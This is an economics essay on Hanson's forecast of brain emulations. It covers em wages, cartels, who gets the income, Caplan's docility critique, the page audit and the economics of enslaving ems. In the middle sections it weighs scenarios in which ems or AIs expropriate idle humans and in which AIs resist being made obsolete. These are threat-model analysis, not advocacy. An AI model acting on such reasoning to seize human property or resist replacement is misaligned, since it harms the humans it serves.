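Suppose clan A will work for 1.2 times hardware cost and produces one unit an hour, so its lowest price per unit is 1.20. Clan B wants 1.5 times hardware cost but produces 1.3 units an hour, so its lowest price is 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15. The employer hires B, even though B demands more per hour. If A is B's closest rival, B can charge just under 1.20 per unit and earn almost 1.56 times hardware cost, more than the 1.5 it wanted. If A became willing to work for hardware cost alone, its price would fall to 1.00, and B would lose the work unless it lowered its demand to just under 1.3. A clan that is 30% more productive than its rivals can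 therefore earn up to about 30% over hardware cost even when they accept hardware cost alone, but it then loses the work if it insists on more.

The size of such leads would depend on how human ability varies. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback of his book, Hanson estimates from today's wage distribution that the best of ten billion people at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person. A median worker who accepts a wage that only covers hardware therefore charges about as much per unit of output as a top worker who wants four times that wage, so ordinary people's willingness to work for little would barely affect wages.

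Hanson estimates that the best person is only a little over 3% more productive than the second best and 5% more productive than the third. A runner-up who is 3% less productive but asks for 5% less gets the work, so small differences in willingness to work for less decide who fills the jobs. If the top two are equally willing, the winner's 3% lead is worth about 20 minutes of extra leisure in a ten-hour day. Hanson thinks this is an underestimate, partly because real abilities may vary more at the extremes than the bell curve he used implies.

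In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of hardware cost by the time 1,000 people have been scanned to compete for jobs and engineers have 1,000 useful mind tweaks. Trying each tweak on each person would give employers a million variants to choose from, so the estimate doesn't require many humans to be willing to be scanned. Wages in that range could leave ems with anywhere from very little to three quarters of their pay after hardware costs.

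### What could keep wages up?

A shortage of suitable people could keep em wages high. The first scans would destroy the brain, and in *How Culturally Plastic?* Hanson quotes a critic who would see an offer to upload him and destroy his body as a threat of murder, and who expects ems to inherit that reaction. If nearly every talented person felt this way, the few ems in each trade could charge almost what humans charge. Hanson also suggests that, if scanning stayed expensive, copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all jobs, which could limit competition. But ems can retrain for other trades, so a clan with no rivals in its trade can't charge more than an outsider's reservation wage plus the cost of training, adjusted for any difference in skill.

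Clans might also form cartels. According to *Boost For Being Best*, if the best two clans agreed on wages but still competed with the third, the best could take 30 extra minutes of leisure a day instead of 20, and the second-best could take 10 instead of zero. Each would gain only ten minutes because the third clan is nearly as good. To gain much more, the cartel would have to include many more clans.

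An agreement among clans to keep wages up may be easier to reach than it sounds. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans who know each other very well, and 1,000 negotiators can meet in one hall, while a human trade union has to organise thousands or millions of people. But a clan that broke the agreement could copy itself until it supplied the whole market, so it would have a stronger incentive to cheat than most members of a human cartel.

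A clan would also have to stop its own members from undercutting it, since a copy facing deletion would accept low pay to survive. Hanson thinks clans would succeed, because those that failed to coordinate wages internally could not recover their spending on training and marketing, and would disappear. But if contracts can stop a copy from accepting a lower wage even to save its life, similar contracts between clans might hold a cartel together. To prevent that, courts would have to refuse to enforce the contracts between clans, so whether wages reach the Malthusian level could depend on competition law as much as on anybody's values.

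Governments might limit copying directly or set a minimum wage. Hanson argues in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that a gap between an em's wage and its running cost rewards cheating. If an em costs $10 a year to run and the legal wage is $100, anyone who runs a hidden copy against its will gains $90 a year, and catching them might mean inspecting every object that could contain a computer. Businesses could also move to places without such laws. Even so, a limit doesn't need perfect enforcement to raise wages. A hidden workforce large enough to lower the general wage would be easier to find than a single hidden em, because it would use a great deal of power and cooling.

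The forum discussion *Superintelligence 18* considers a gentler limit, under which a person and all their copies would share one vote and one basic income. Anyone who made more copies would have to divide the same income among them. This would protect clans that make few copies from poverty. Another contributor pointed out that it wouldn't protect the average em, because most ems would belong to the clans that had made the most copies.

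### Who receives the income?

Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income in the em era than they do now. Ems might keep little of that income, because they have to pay for their hardware. If wages settle at 1.2 times hardware cost, five sixths of an em's pay goes to whoever owns the hardware, compared with a quarter if wages settle at four times hardware cost. Ems' reservation wages therefore affect how income is divided between workers and hardware owners, even where they hardly affect growth.

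At the start, biological humans own nearly everything. In the growth example, where computer prices halve every two years, a human wage of $50,000 would shrink to about $1,600 after ten years of full competition with machines. Over the same ten years, $10,000 invested at the 48% annual return that savers would demand would grow to about $500,000 if all returns were reinvested. Hanson wrote in 1994 that people could stop working "yet get richer and richer". In an Econlib account of a conversation with Hanson, Caplan reports that they almost completely agree that humans will consume far more than subsistence while machines earn only subsistence. He objects to calling such humans marginalised, because they would be fabulously wealthy and, as owners, ultimately in charge.

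*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, looks at who would receive the income if machines did all the work. Many people don't have $10,000 to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no stock. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce computers or robots.

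The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. For US income before redistribution, it is 0.42. Trammell and Patel calculate that if all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, it would rise to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63. For stock ownership, which is closer than overall wealth to the assets that would gain from automation, the coefficient is above 0.9. The gap between rich and poor countries might also widen, because poor countries have gained ground mainly by putting cheap labour to better use, which would no longer help them.

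These calculations are about designed AI and robots, whose owners receive everything the machines earn. Ems who kept part of their wages would reduce the owners' share, but that wouldn't help a human with no savings.

In 1994 Hanson recommended that people prepare by diversifying, for example by trading part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. This could work well while ems seem remote, but an investor who expected them within five years would pay very little for a lawyer's earnings after that date, so diversifying would be hardest when people most wanted to do it. Hanson also warned that people might choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians fix the mistake. He would rather tax ems and their copies and compensate the losers than ban ems, although he noted that, counted per copy, this would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich.

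Taxing the owners of capital would avoid that, but capital can move abroad. Trammell and Patel calculate that if one of two countries raised its tax and investors put all new money into the other, the lower-tax country would have twice as much capital after about a decade at a 5% return, and within a year at 100%. If an em economy doubled every month, as Hanson assumes, the same shift could take less than a month. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a guide to proposals for redistribution, starts from the same danger that people with little saved when machines take over will be unable to support themselves. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which economic concentration breaks down democratic institutions, which would leave nobody to redistribute income.

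The taste for human service would slow growth, but it would also let some humans keep earning wages. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of concerts, where the audience pays partly for a human performer. Hanson told io9 that for humans with neither assets nor such work, charity from ems might be a chance to become an em.

### Would ems let human owners keep their property?

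Working ems would far outnumber rich humans who do no work, and could kill them and take their wealth. Hanson suggests in the book, in a passage Caplan's Bet On It review quotes at length, that humans could become the retirees of the em world. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everybody relies on, and partly because they know and like many retirees. Ems might spare humans for the same reasons if they used the same institutions as humans and had human friends. Hanson calls this "a reasonable hope".

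Hanson made a similar argument in 1994. Short people could kill all the tall people, he argued, but they don't, because they know that blond people might be next and some of their best friends are tall. He thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, so he advised against banishing ems to space or the oceans, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily. This makes his own proposal to tax ems to compensate humans delicate.

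Caplan replies that ems have far more time in which to change their minds. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be about 40%. The calculation is

1 − 0.995^n

where n is the number of generations, and it gives 39% when n is 100. Hanson responded on Overcoming Bias that he had offered a hope and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what happens after the year or two that the em era lasts. Caplan wasn't satisfied, and asked in his Econlib rejoinder what, if anything, was wrong with his argument.

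The arithmetic is right, but it assumes 100 generations in a year. In Hanson's forecast, a typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so it experiences about a thousand years each calendar year. With 30-year generations, that makes 33 generations and a risk of about 15%. If a generation is the length of an em's career, which Hanson estimates at a few centuries, there are three or four generations and the risk is under 2%.

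The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, so that each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property however well earlier generations behaved. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the em world's institutions are fragile and a 90% chance that they are sound. If they are fragile, each generation has a 5% chance of seizing human property, and if they are sound, none ever does. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the risk over 100 generations is only about 10%. Something like this seems more realistic than independence, because the laws would persist and later generations of ems would mostly be copies of the same thousand or so people.

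With 30-year generations, however, Caplan's 0.5% amounts to one expropriation every 6,000 years on average. Human societies have confiscated property much more often than that, so the figure is not pessimistic. The risk might also rise as ems and humans lost touch. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, one second of human speech would seem to last nearly 17 minutes. That would make friendship difficult, so Hanson's comparison has to depend mostly on shared institutions.

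Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that AIs that owned property would have a reason to respect the property of idle humans, even without friendship between them. He compares this to Alaska, whose residents own property worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. Assadi thinks this protection would fail if one AI became powerful enough to ignore all the others, if AIs could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules among themselves, or if a separate and much stronger society of AIs met humanity suddenly, as British settlers met the Tasmanians.

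In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) objects that AIs could draw a simple line between owners who still produce something and owners who don't, so those who still work would have little to fear. Assadi replies that AIs that are useful today expect newer ones to make them obsolete, and won't want a rule that lets others kill the useless. He adds, more tentatively, that AIs might want to retire. Filan doubts this, because a company building an AI to work would prefer one that doesn't want to retire.

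Ems fit Assadi's argument better than the AIs he has in mind. Hanson expects em minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, as human minds do with age, so every long-lived em would eventually have to stop working. Most would then run slowly to save money, and would depend as much as humans do on courts and banks run by much faster minds. A working em that voted to seize the property of slow, unproductive people would put its own retirement at risk. Mental ageing may therefore be one of the better protections that human owners have, although a growth forecast can ignore it. It protects them only if ems own something to retire on, and the protection is weaker if a few large clans can coordinate well enough to exempt their own retirees.

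Humans could also lose their wealth without violence or a clear breach of the rules. For example, em legislators might tax idle wealth at 0.1% a year, counting years as ems experience them. If ems ran 1,000 times faster than humans, the tax would take 63% of an idle human fortune in one calendar year.

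## Would employers copy only docile people?

Ems would tax idle humans only if they wanted something for themselves, and Caplan doubts they would. In his Bet On It review, he notes that Hanson repeatedly infers what ems would do from what humans typically do, yet expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan asks why that sample wouldn't consist largely of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. If it did, he says, most of the detail in Hanson's book would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

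Docility here means a readiness to obey without resisting or making demands of one's own. Caplan (2016) concludes that ems would differ only modestly from general AI, meaning software designed or trained to do most human work. He calls talk of ems' love lives and religiosity silly. Hanson took him to mean that every em would lack a personality, but Caplan (2016) replied that he meant a large majority would have "little human personality".

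Caplan (2016) thinks employers would select for docility itself, even if docile people were no better at the work, because owners don't have to spend resources frightening docile workers into compliance. He points out that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, though whether ems would be slaves is a separate question. Docile ems would also be safer for humans. Caplan expects humans to stay in charge of politics and business if ems are robot-like, and to suffer terribly if ems are like people. But safety gives a single employer little reason to choose docile ems. The employer keeps the whole profit from a brilliant, wilful em, while everyone who owns property shares the risk of a revolt, so selection for safety would probably need a law.

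### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that workers have already varied widely in their hours and submissiveness. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, or roughly twelve hours a day with Sundays off. Workers in rich countries today accept far more open ranking and dominance at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Hanson thinks we could understand somewhat more submissive and hard-working ems by analogy with ourselves, as we still do with people in the past.

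This is a good reply to the claim that long hours make people into robots. It is weaker against Caplan's main point, because factories in 1830 hired from the general population, while an em employer could choose one person in a million. Caplan's rejoinder doesn't address the reply.

Hanson's other main reply is that the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to ems. *Alexander on Age of Em* uses Scott Alexander as an example. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had predicted in a review of the book that employers would reduce ems to creatures that think only about their current task. Yet he has a demanding full-time job and also writes long, careful essays, and Hanson doubts that he would get more done if he took drugs to forget sex and stop his mind wandering. Workers who take breaks produce more, whatever their motivation, and people whose minds wander notice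 problems that nobody asked them to look for. Hanson adds that people who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics.

The point about office politics is the weakest of these, because a worker can win a promotion that way without producing more than a rival. An employer who could run trial copies of both might prefer the one who lost. Caplan's broader objection to the comparison is that today's most productive people are free to quit and ems might not be.

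In *My Caplan Turing Test*, a post in which he tries to state Caplan's position fairly, Hanson argues that docility could outweigh other qualities only if em rebellions were frequent and very damaging. He also thinks docility is poorly suited to jobs that require creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuasion. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, gives a reason why initiative would matter more for ems than for us. If a human owner checked on ordinary ems once a day, the ems would experience three or four years between checks, about as long as a shipowner went without hearing from a crew on the longest voyages. An em without initiative would spend those years waiting for orders. Owners could appoint em managers to give the orders, but those managers would need initiative themselves.

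### The five-page audit

Hanson asked Caplan how accurate the book was compared with what other social scientists would achieve by applying simple, standard theories to the same task. Caplan (2016) put it at the 20th percentile. He said that the whole analysis depends on which people employers copy, and that no standard theory predicts this. He thought that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson thought that much less of the book depended on docility, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

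In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan quotes and comments on 23 passages from five pages of Hanson's book (189, 216, 241, 304 and 336), which he chose at random from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He agrees, for instance, that copying productive teams whole would help good firms displace bad ones. But he sees no reason why robot-like ems would form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. He admits that he doesn't know how to score the exercise, but lowers his estimate to "only 80% wrong".

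In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson gets a lower figure. He sets aside four passages: one that Caplan said he couldn't judge, one where they differ over the word "participate", and two that he thinks Caplan misread. Of the remaining 19, Caplan accepts seven and disputes 12, or 63%. Six of the disputes depend on docility, including whether ems would feel at home among their copies or pretend to be ill to avoid an obligation. The other six are about computer security, where innovations come from, the size of cities, and how much of the world's wealth humans would keep. Hanson says that without the docility disputes, Caplan would find him only 31% wrong.

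Caplan and Hanson each count in a way that favours his own side. Caplan rejected or couldn't judge 16 of the 23 passages, which is 70%, and he gets to 80% only if the three he marked "Very vague, but ok" also count as failures. Hanson gets 31% by treating all six docility passages as correct. Leaving them out would give six disputes in 13, or 46%. Hanson also groups Caplan's objection to a passage about product variety with the disputes over who owns what, though that objection assumes robot-like ems and so depends on docility.

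The sample is too small to settle much. Even if the 19 verdicts were independent, 63% would be compatible with anything from about 40% to 80% for those chapters as a whole. But all six docility disputes come from two pages, 241 and 304, so the verdicts aren't independent, and a different draw could easily have included more such pages or none. Caplan also chose which passages to quote from pages on which Hanson counts about 35 claims. Half the book had no chance of being drawn, including the chapters on subjects such as cooling, where an em's temperament hardly matters.

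There is also no em economy to compare the passages with. Caplan's audit measures how often he disagrees with Hanson, and no outside economist has repeated it. The audit is more informative about which forecasts depend on docility. Nearly every dispute about identity and clans depends on whether ems are docile, but few of those about growth, cities or human wealth do.

### Are docile people more productive?

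Hanson complained that Caplan cited no research on productive workers. Plenty exists, although none of it measures docility itself. Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, openness to experience and neuroticism. Agreeableness is the closest to docility, since its components include modesty and compliance, according to *Crossover of Work Engagement*. The paper also lists altruism, trust and tender-mindedness, so a very agreeable person is unlikely to be indifferent to other people.

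The link between personality and performance is weak. *Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2022) combined 54 meta-analyses covering more than half a million people. Conscientiousness had the strongest correlation with performance, at 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other traits had correlations of about 0.1, so each accounts for about 1% of the differences in performance. Even the figure for conscientiousness may be too high. *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Kepes and McDaniel, 2015) found that earlier estimates for job performance were about 0.06 too high, mainly because journals had published too few of the studies that found small effects.

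These results don't support Hanson's suspicion that docility gets in the way of good work, at least on average. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences* (2022), a review of 142 meta-analyses, found that agreeableness was associated with desirable outcomes for 93% of 275 variables, with an average correlation of 0.16. But the components of a broad trait can differ in how they relate to job performance, which is why Judge et al. (2013) compared broad and narrower traits as predictors of it. Compliance could have a more or less favorable relationship with performance than agreeableness as a whole.

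The effects of personality also depend on the job, as Michael Wilmot and Deniz Ones conclude in University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs*. Wilmot, a psychologist, says in University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success* that conscientiousness seems to help less in highly complex jobs. Hanson expects an em economy to employ more lawyers and fewer janitors, so conscientiousness would matter less in its typical job than the averages suggest.

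Other traits matter more in creative work. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Model and Innovation Behavior*, combined 91 papers and found that innovation correlated at 0.41 with openness, 0.35 with extraversion, 0.29 with conscientiousness and only 0.12 with agreeableness. The people in these studies rated their own innovation, which probably inflates the figures, since people who say they are imaginative will also tend to say they have new ideas. In *Different personality factors drive work and non-work creativity*, where supervisors did the rating, the correlations were 0.30 for both openness and extraversion and 0.26 for conscientiousness. An employer looking for inventive ems would therefore tend to get curious, outgoing ones.

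Caplan's humble workaholic does worse than might be expected. In *Does Workaholism Prefer Task Performance or Contextual Performance?*, Cheng and Gu (2022) separated how well people do their own tasks from their extra efforts at work, such as helping colleagues. Working excessively had a correlation of only 0.03 with doing one's own tasks well, and working compulsively had no correlation with it. Their correlations with extra efforts were 0.28 and 0.18, respectively. Cheng and Gu suggest that workaholics want praise and recognition, which does not seem humble. *Work addiction and personality* (Kun, Takacs and colleagues, 2020) found that work addiction was most strongly associated with perfectionism, measures of self-esteem, and a tendency to bad moods. Some workaholics must be humble and cheerful, but an employer would have to look for them.

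Long hours matter to an em's employer in a way these studies don't capture, because hardware costs money even while its em rests. But an employer can avoid paying for rest by using spurs, even if the person copied loves time off. This works only if that person accepts what happens to the copy, so a firm that relied on spurs would select for that acceptance instead of a love of work.

Research on teams partly supports Caplan. According to *Composition considerations for fluid teams*, meta-analyses find that teams with higher average levels of traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness perform better or no differently, while teams whose members vary widely in these traits perform worse or no differently. A team copied from one suitable person would have a high average and almost no variation, but it would also have only one person's ideas.

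All these findings are correlations. In PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality* (2022), Zell and Lesick warn that good performance might change people's personalities, or that something like social class might affect both. This doesn't matter much to an employer deciding whom to copy, because copying the best performers also copies the traits that go with performance, whatever the cause. It would matter to an employer who hoped to improve an em by tweaking its mind to make it more obedient.

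### How docile would the chosen few be?

Neither Caplan nor Hanson calculated how much selection would change the average em, so the rough calculation below is our own. It assumes that productivity and docility both follow bell curves, and that correlations measured in ordinary workers also hold among the very best, which nobody has checked.

Suppose that employers copy the most productive one person in a million. On average, these people are 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean.) If a trait has a correlation of r with productivity, its average among the people chosen is

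r × 4.95

standard deviations above the mean. Docility with a correlation of 0.1, like that of agreeableness, would be up by about 0.5. Roughly three people in ten are already at least that docile, and about three in ten of the people chosen would still be less docile than average. For the average em to be 3 standard deviations up, a level that only about one person in 740 reaches, the correlation would have to be about 0.6. That is three times the figure for conscientiousness, the best predictor of performance among the five traits. Choosing for productivity alone would not fill the world with robot-like ems.

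But Caplan expects employers to choose for docility as well, which raises the question of how much productivity they would have to give up. Hanson estimates that the best of ten billion people is four to five times as productive as the median, which implies that each standard deviation adds about 26% to output. The table compares three ways to choose one person in a million, again assuming a correlation of 0.1 between productivity and docility.

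| Whom employers copy | Average productivity (standard deviations above the mean) | Average docility (standard deviations above the mean) | Output per em |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most productive one in a million | 4.95 | 0.5 | 100 |
| The most docile tenth of the most productive one in 100,000 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 90 |
| The most docile thousandth of the most productive one in 1,000 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 70 |

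By giving up a tenth of output, employers could get ems who are on average more docile than about 70 people in 71. This would be profitable if it cut the total cost of an em, including pay, supervision and hardware, by more than a tenth. Selecting for docility could therefore be worthwhile even without any rebellions, if obedient ems asked for less pay and needed fewer managers. Hanson is wrong that it is worthwhile only if rebellions are frequent.

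Employers would lose money on extremely docile ems if docility cut output too far. An em that produces 30% less has to cost 30% less, but its hardware costs the same. Even if the docile em worked for its hardware cost alone, it would be the better buy only if a more talented em cost over 1.4 times as much. Talented ems might well cost that much if few people agreed to be scanned. If many did, competition between talented clans would already have pushed their wages close to hardware cost, and employers would gain little by replacing them with less able but more obedient ems.

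Besides being docile, Caplan's ems are humble, work all the time, have little personal life and never complain. If these four traits were unrelated and employers wanted people in the top tenth for each, only one person in 10,000 would qualify. Employers choosing one person in a million could then pick only the most productive hundredth of those who qualified, and output would be about 40% lower than if they had chosen for productivity alone. The loss of output would be smaller if the traits tend to go together, as humility and not complaining probably do. A weak interest in family or religion might come with them, or employers might have to select for it separately, which would reduce output further.

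Employers would also have fewer people to choose from than these figures assume. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that because early scans would be fatal, the first people scanned will be volunteers who see ems as human and expect decent treatment, unless someone kills them against their will. With only 1,000 volunteers for a job, choosing only from the most docile tenth would reduce the best em's output by about 16%, compared with 10% in the table. The volunteers might already be unusual. Someone who lets an employer take their brain apart could be extraordinarily obedient, or could be ambitious and expect to run the company afterward.

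## Would emulated workers be paid, indebted or enslaved?

Even an ambitious em might obey if its employer could punish it and it had nowhere else to go. Caplan expects employers both to use this power and to choose docile people to copy, and predicts that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves". Hanson expects most ems to be free, though many would be in debt. Whether ems are enslaved matters to a wage forecast because an owner can make a slave work regardless of its reservation wage, the lowest wage it would accept.

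### Caplan's case for slavery

Caplan argues that humans would treat ems as slaves. He thinks most people and the law won't see ems as human, because human sympathy evolved to help humans cooperate and extends only weakly to anything else. Humans will at first decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, so without moral or legal barriers they will do whatever is profitable. An employer's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that it doesn't know how much they can do, and this reason is weaker if it has picked docile workers. Copying then removes that ignorance. He sees no reason for humans to relent later, since kindness costs more as the number of ems grows and docile ems are unlikely to rebel. Caplan doesn't believe that ems would be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome for humans.

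The step about knowledge explains why he thinks ems would fare worse than many slaves did. An owner who threatened to kill every slave who produced less than the best tenth do would have to kill nine in ten, including many who were doing their best. An owner who can't tell laziness from inability therefore does better with modest quotas and some rewards. With ems, an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and hold all later copies to the standard they set.

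This works for a task that stays the same. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey doubts that em jobs would stay uniform long enough, given how much ems would experience between human inspections. An employer can learn from a trial how quickly a lawyer can check a standard lease, but not how long she should need to find the flaw in an unusual one. The employer could give the same case to a second copy and compare, but that would double the hardware bill. Copies in a trial might also hold back if they knew that their best performance would become everyone's quota.

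Hanson argued that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. In an exchange with him, Caplan replies that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, and that Soviet and Nazi camps produced little because their main aim was to crush enemies. Caplan's example of terror working on a complex task is the Soviet nuclear programme, in which Stalin's top scientists worked in fear of death, couldn't flee, and built a bomb quickly.

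The Soviet atomic bomb is good evidence that frightened people can do difficult physics, but weak evidence that fear improved their work. Soviet scientists worked from stolen American designs, and the leading ones received prizes, cars and country houses when they succeeded. The American scientists who built the first bomb had no design to copy and were free to resign.

### Four ways to control a worker

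After Caplan told him to read the literature on slavery, Hanson summarised what he found in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and describes four common ways of dividing them.

| Arrangement | What the worker controls | How the owner gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Almost nothing | Takes the output and uses threats of pain to get more |
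| Mixed control | Many details of the job | Takes most of the output, but lets the worker keep some income or status |
| Debt | Job, home and daily life | Collects a fixed payment, a share of income, or both |
| Ransom | Everything, once the sale is complete | Sells the worker's freedom to the worker or the worker's associates |

Hanson thinks full control of workers suits simple work such as digging silver or picking cotton. Resentful workers do badly at jobs that need judgement, attention or a pleasant manner, and can easily sabotage them, so owners have usually given skilled slaves more freedom and a share of their earnings. He expects most em jobs to be complex. Full control might survive in some parts of a large economy, but in a typical job an owner would gain little that a lender couldn't, and would lose some of the worker's motivation. The lawyer's copy, for example, is in debt to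 a lender for the price of its hardware.

Poverty would also be less likely to lead to slavery for ems than it was for humans. People have sold themselves or their children into slavery to avoid starving. An em that can't afford to run at full speed can run more slowly and stay free.

### What the history of slavery supports

Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and made up about 10% of the population of the Roman Empire and the US South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected him, noting that slaves were 25% of the population in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. According to Econlib's entry on slavery, slaves were one third of the 12.3 million people in the slave states by the start of the Civil War. Hanson replied in the comments at Overcoming Bias that his 10% was for the whole United States.

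The correction weakens Hanson's case, because the South, like the economy he forecasts, had competitive markets and plenty of credit. Hanson had suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why owners didn't convert slaves into debtors. Bradley Hansen cited historians' work on the well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves, and Hanson answered that well-developed markets can still fail. Bradley Hansen also objected to counting indentured servants, who sold their labour for a fixed term, as temporary slaves.

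Freedom looks even rarer if we count other kinds of forced labour. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, include serfdom and conclude that most labour transactions through much of history relied on force or the threat of it. Hanson's argument that slavery has been rare therefore depends on a narrow definition, though he is right that ancient societies never came close to enslaving everyone. An em legally tied to one employer would resemble a serf.

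Hanson's view of which jobs suit threats has much better historical support. According to Econlib, nearly three quarters of American slaves worked on plantations, where punishment was generally the cheaper way to get more work. Owners found rewards cheaper for jobs that needed skill or initiative. Some slave carpenters and masons chose their own employers, lived apart from their masters and paid them a fixed sum or a share of their earnings.

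Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explains this pattern with a model in which jobs differ in how much effort and care they need. Pain and close supervision suit work that depends mostly on effort, and ordinary rewards suit work that depends on care. In the mines of colonial Potosí, for example, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while free men did the skilled cutting at the seam. Even the galley slave, one of Hanson's examples of full control, is a poor example of work that depends only on effort, because the best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers. Saccal (2021), in *Efficiency wage (and slavery) efficiency*, also pairs pain with effort and rewards with care, using a more formal model.

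Care matters more when a worker can damage something valuable. By Fenoaltea's figures, a slave on an American plantation worked with about $200 of easily damaged property, a quarter of the average slave's price. A slave in a Roman vineyard tended vines that had cost about five times the slave's price to plant. Most of Hanson's ems would do desk jobs such as engineering and finance, where one bad decision could cost far more than years of the em's hardware, so they are more like the vineyard slave.

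Where effort mattered most, though, coercion raised output a great deal, mainly by taking away rest that people would have chosen. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slaves working in gangs produced about 70% more per hour than free farmers. After emancipation, former slaves supplied almost a third less labour, as they took more leisure and women and children left the fields.

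This affects the level of output, and there is little evidence that coercion can make output keep growing. The amount of cotton a slave picked per day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. The historian Edward Baptist attributed the rise to increasingly calibrated torture, but the economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that it came mainly from new varieties of cotton.

Some of the old costs of slavery would be lower for ems. Unlike a slaveholder who killed a slave, an owner who deleted an em would not lose a worker, because they could load another copy. Hanson notes that high interest rates usually made it unprofitable to raise slaves from birth, so most slave populations dwindled unless war supplied new captives. A copied em can start work at once. Because it already has skills, it would also have less protection from coercion. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers avoid learning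 skills that are useful mainly to their current employer, because that employer drives more productive workers harder. This may be one reason coercion is rare in skilled work. An em that trained as a free person would have learned its skills without that deterrent, though its owner would still have trouble getting it to learn anything new.

### The owner's sum

Whether owning an em pays depends heavily on the free wage. Let hardware cost be 1, and let a free em earn w. If employers compete, the em's work is worth about w to them. An owner pays only for the hardware and for monitoring, which costs m. If slavery lowers the em's output by a fraction d, the owner's profit is

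w(1 − d) − 1 − m

so ownership pays only if

d < 1 − (1 + m)/w

Suppose the free wage is 1.05 times hardware cost and monitoring is free. The owner then profits only if d is below about 4.8%, so an em that works 5% less well because it resents its owner loses the owner money. If monitoring requires one enslaved overseer for every 20 workers, it adds 5% of hardware cost per worker, which uses up the whole surplus even if the workers are as keen as free ones. Customers who prefer free labour could also make enslavement unprofitable, since even an owner with no monitoring costs and no loss of motivation could undercut free labour by only 4.8%.

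If a worker's output is worth four times its hardware cost, output could fall by up to 75% before the owner lost money. The owner could employ an overseer for every worker and still make money unless output fell by more than half. Fenoaltea notes that there is no point in owning people who produce no more than their subsistence, and Hanson told io9 that higher wages enticed slavers.

A surplus that large wouldn't last if owners could copy their ems freely. In the American South, the supply of slaves could grow only slowly once Congress had banned imports, and a prime field hand cost more than $1,200 by the mid-1850s, whereas an owner of ems could add a thousand copies within hours. Suppose slavery lowers output by 20% and monitoring costs 5% as much as hardware. Owners would add copies until the pay for a free em's output fell to 1.05/0.8, or about 1.31, times hardware cost. Free ems willing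 to work for less than that would then take the jobs.

Slavery would be most tempting early on, when employers have scanned few people and wages are still several times the cost of hardware. It would also be tempting in any trade where free ems hold out for high pay, because the wages that let free ems live well also make owning ems more profitable.

This changes if threats raise output. Suppose free ems work 80% of the time and earn 1.05 against a hardware cost of 1, and an owner can use threats to make them work all the time without tiring them so much that their work suffers. Output rises by 25%, and the owner clears about 0.31 per em before monitoring costs. Other owners copy the method, and the price of the work falls until a slave only just covers its hardware. A free em still produces 80% as much as a slave, so it earns only 80% of its hardware cost and can't afford to run. Slaves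 replace free ems, even though owners eventually make no surplus. Low wages therefore protect ems from slavery only where slavery makes them less productive, because free ems on low wages have no margin to compete with more productive slaves.

A commenter at Overcoming Bias argues that hardware owners don't need slaves, because they can rent to a driven, inventive free em and take almost everything it earns, since its alternative is not to run at all. An em that earns 1.05 from piecework and pays 1 for hardware has 0.05 left. Producing 5% more would roughly double that remainder, while producing 5% less would leave the em unable to pay for its hardware. In most complex jobs, this pressure would probably get more work out of an em than an overseer could, although a free em that keeps all its hours of rest would still be vulnerable in simple jobs.

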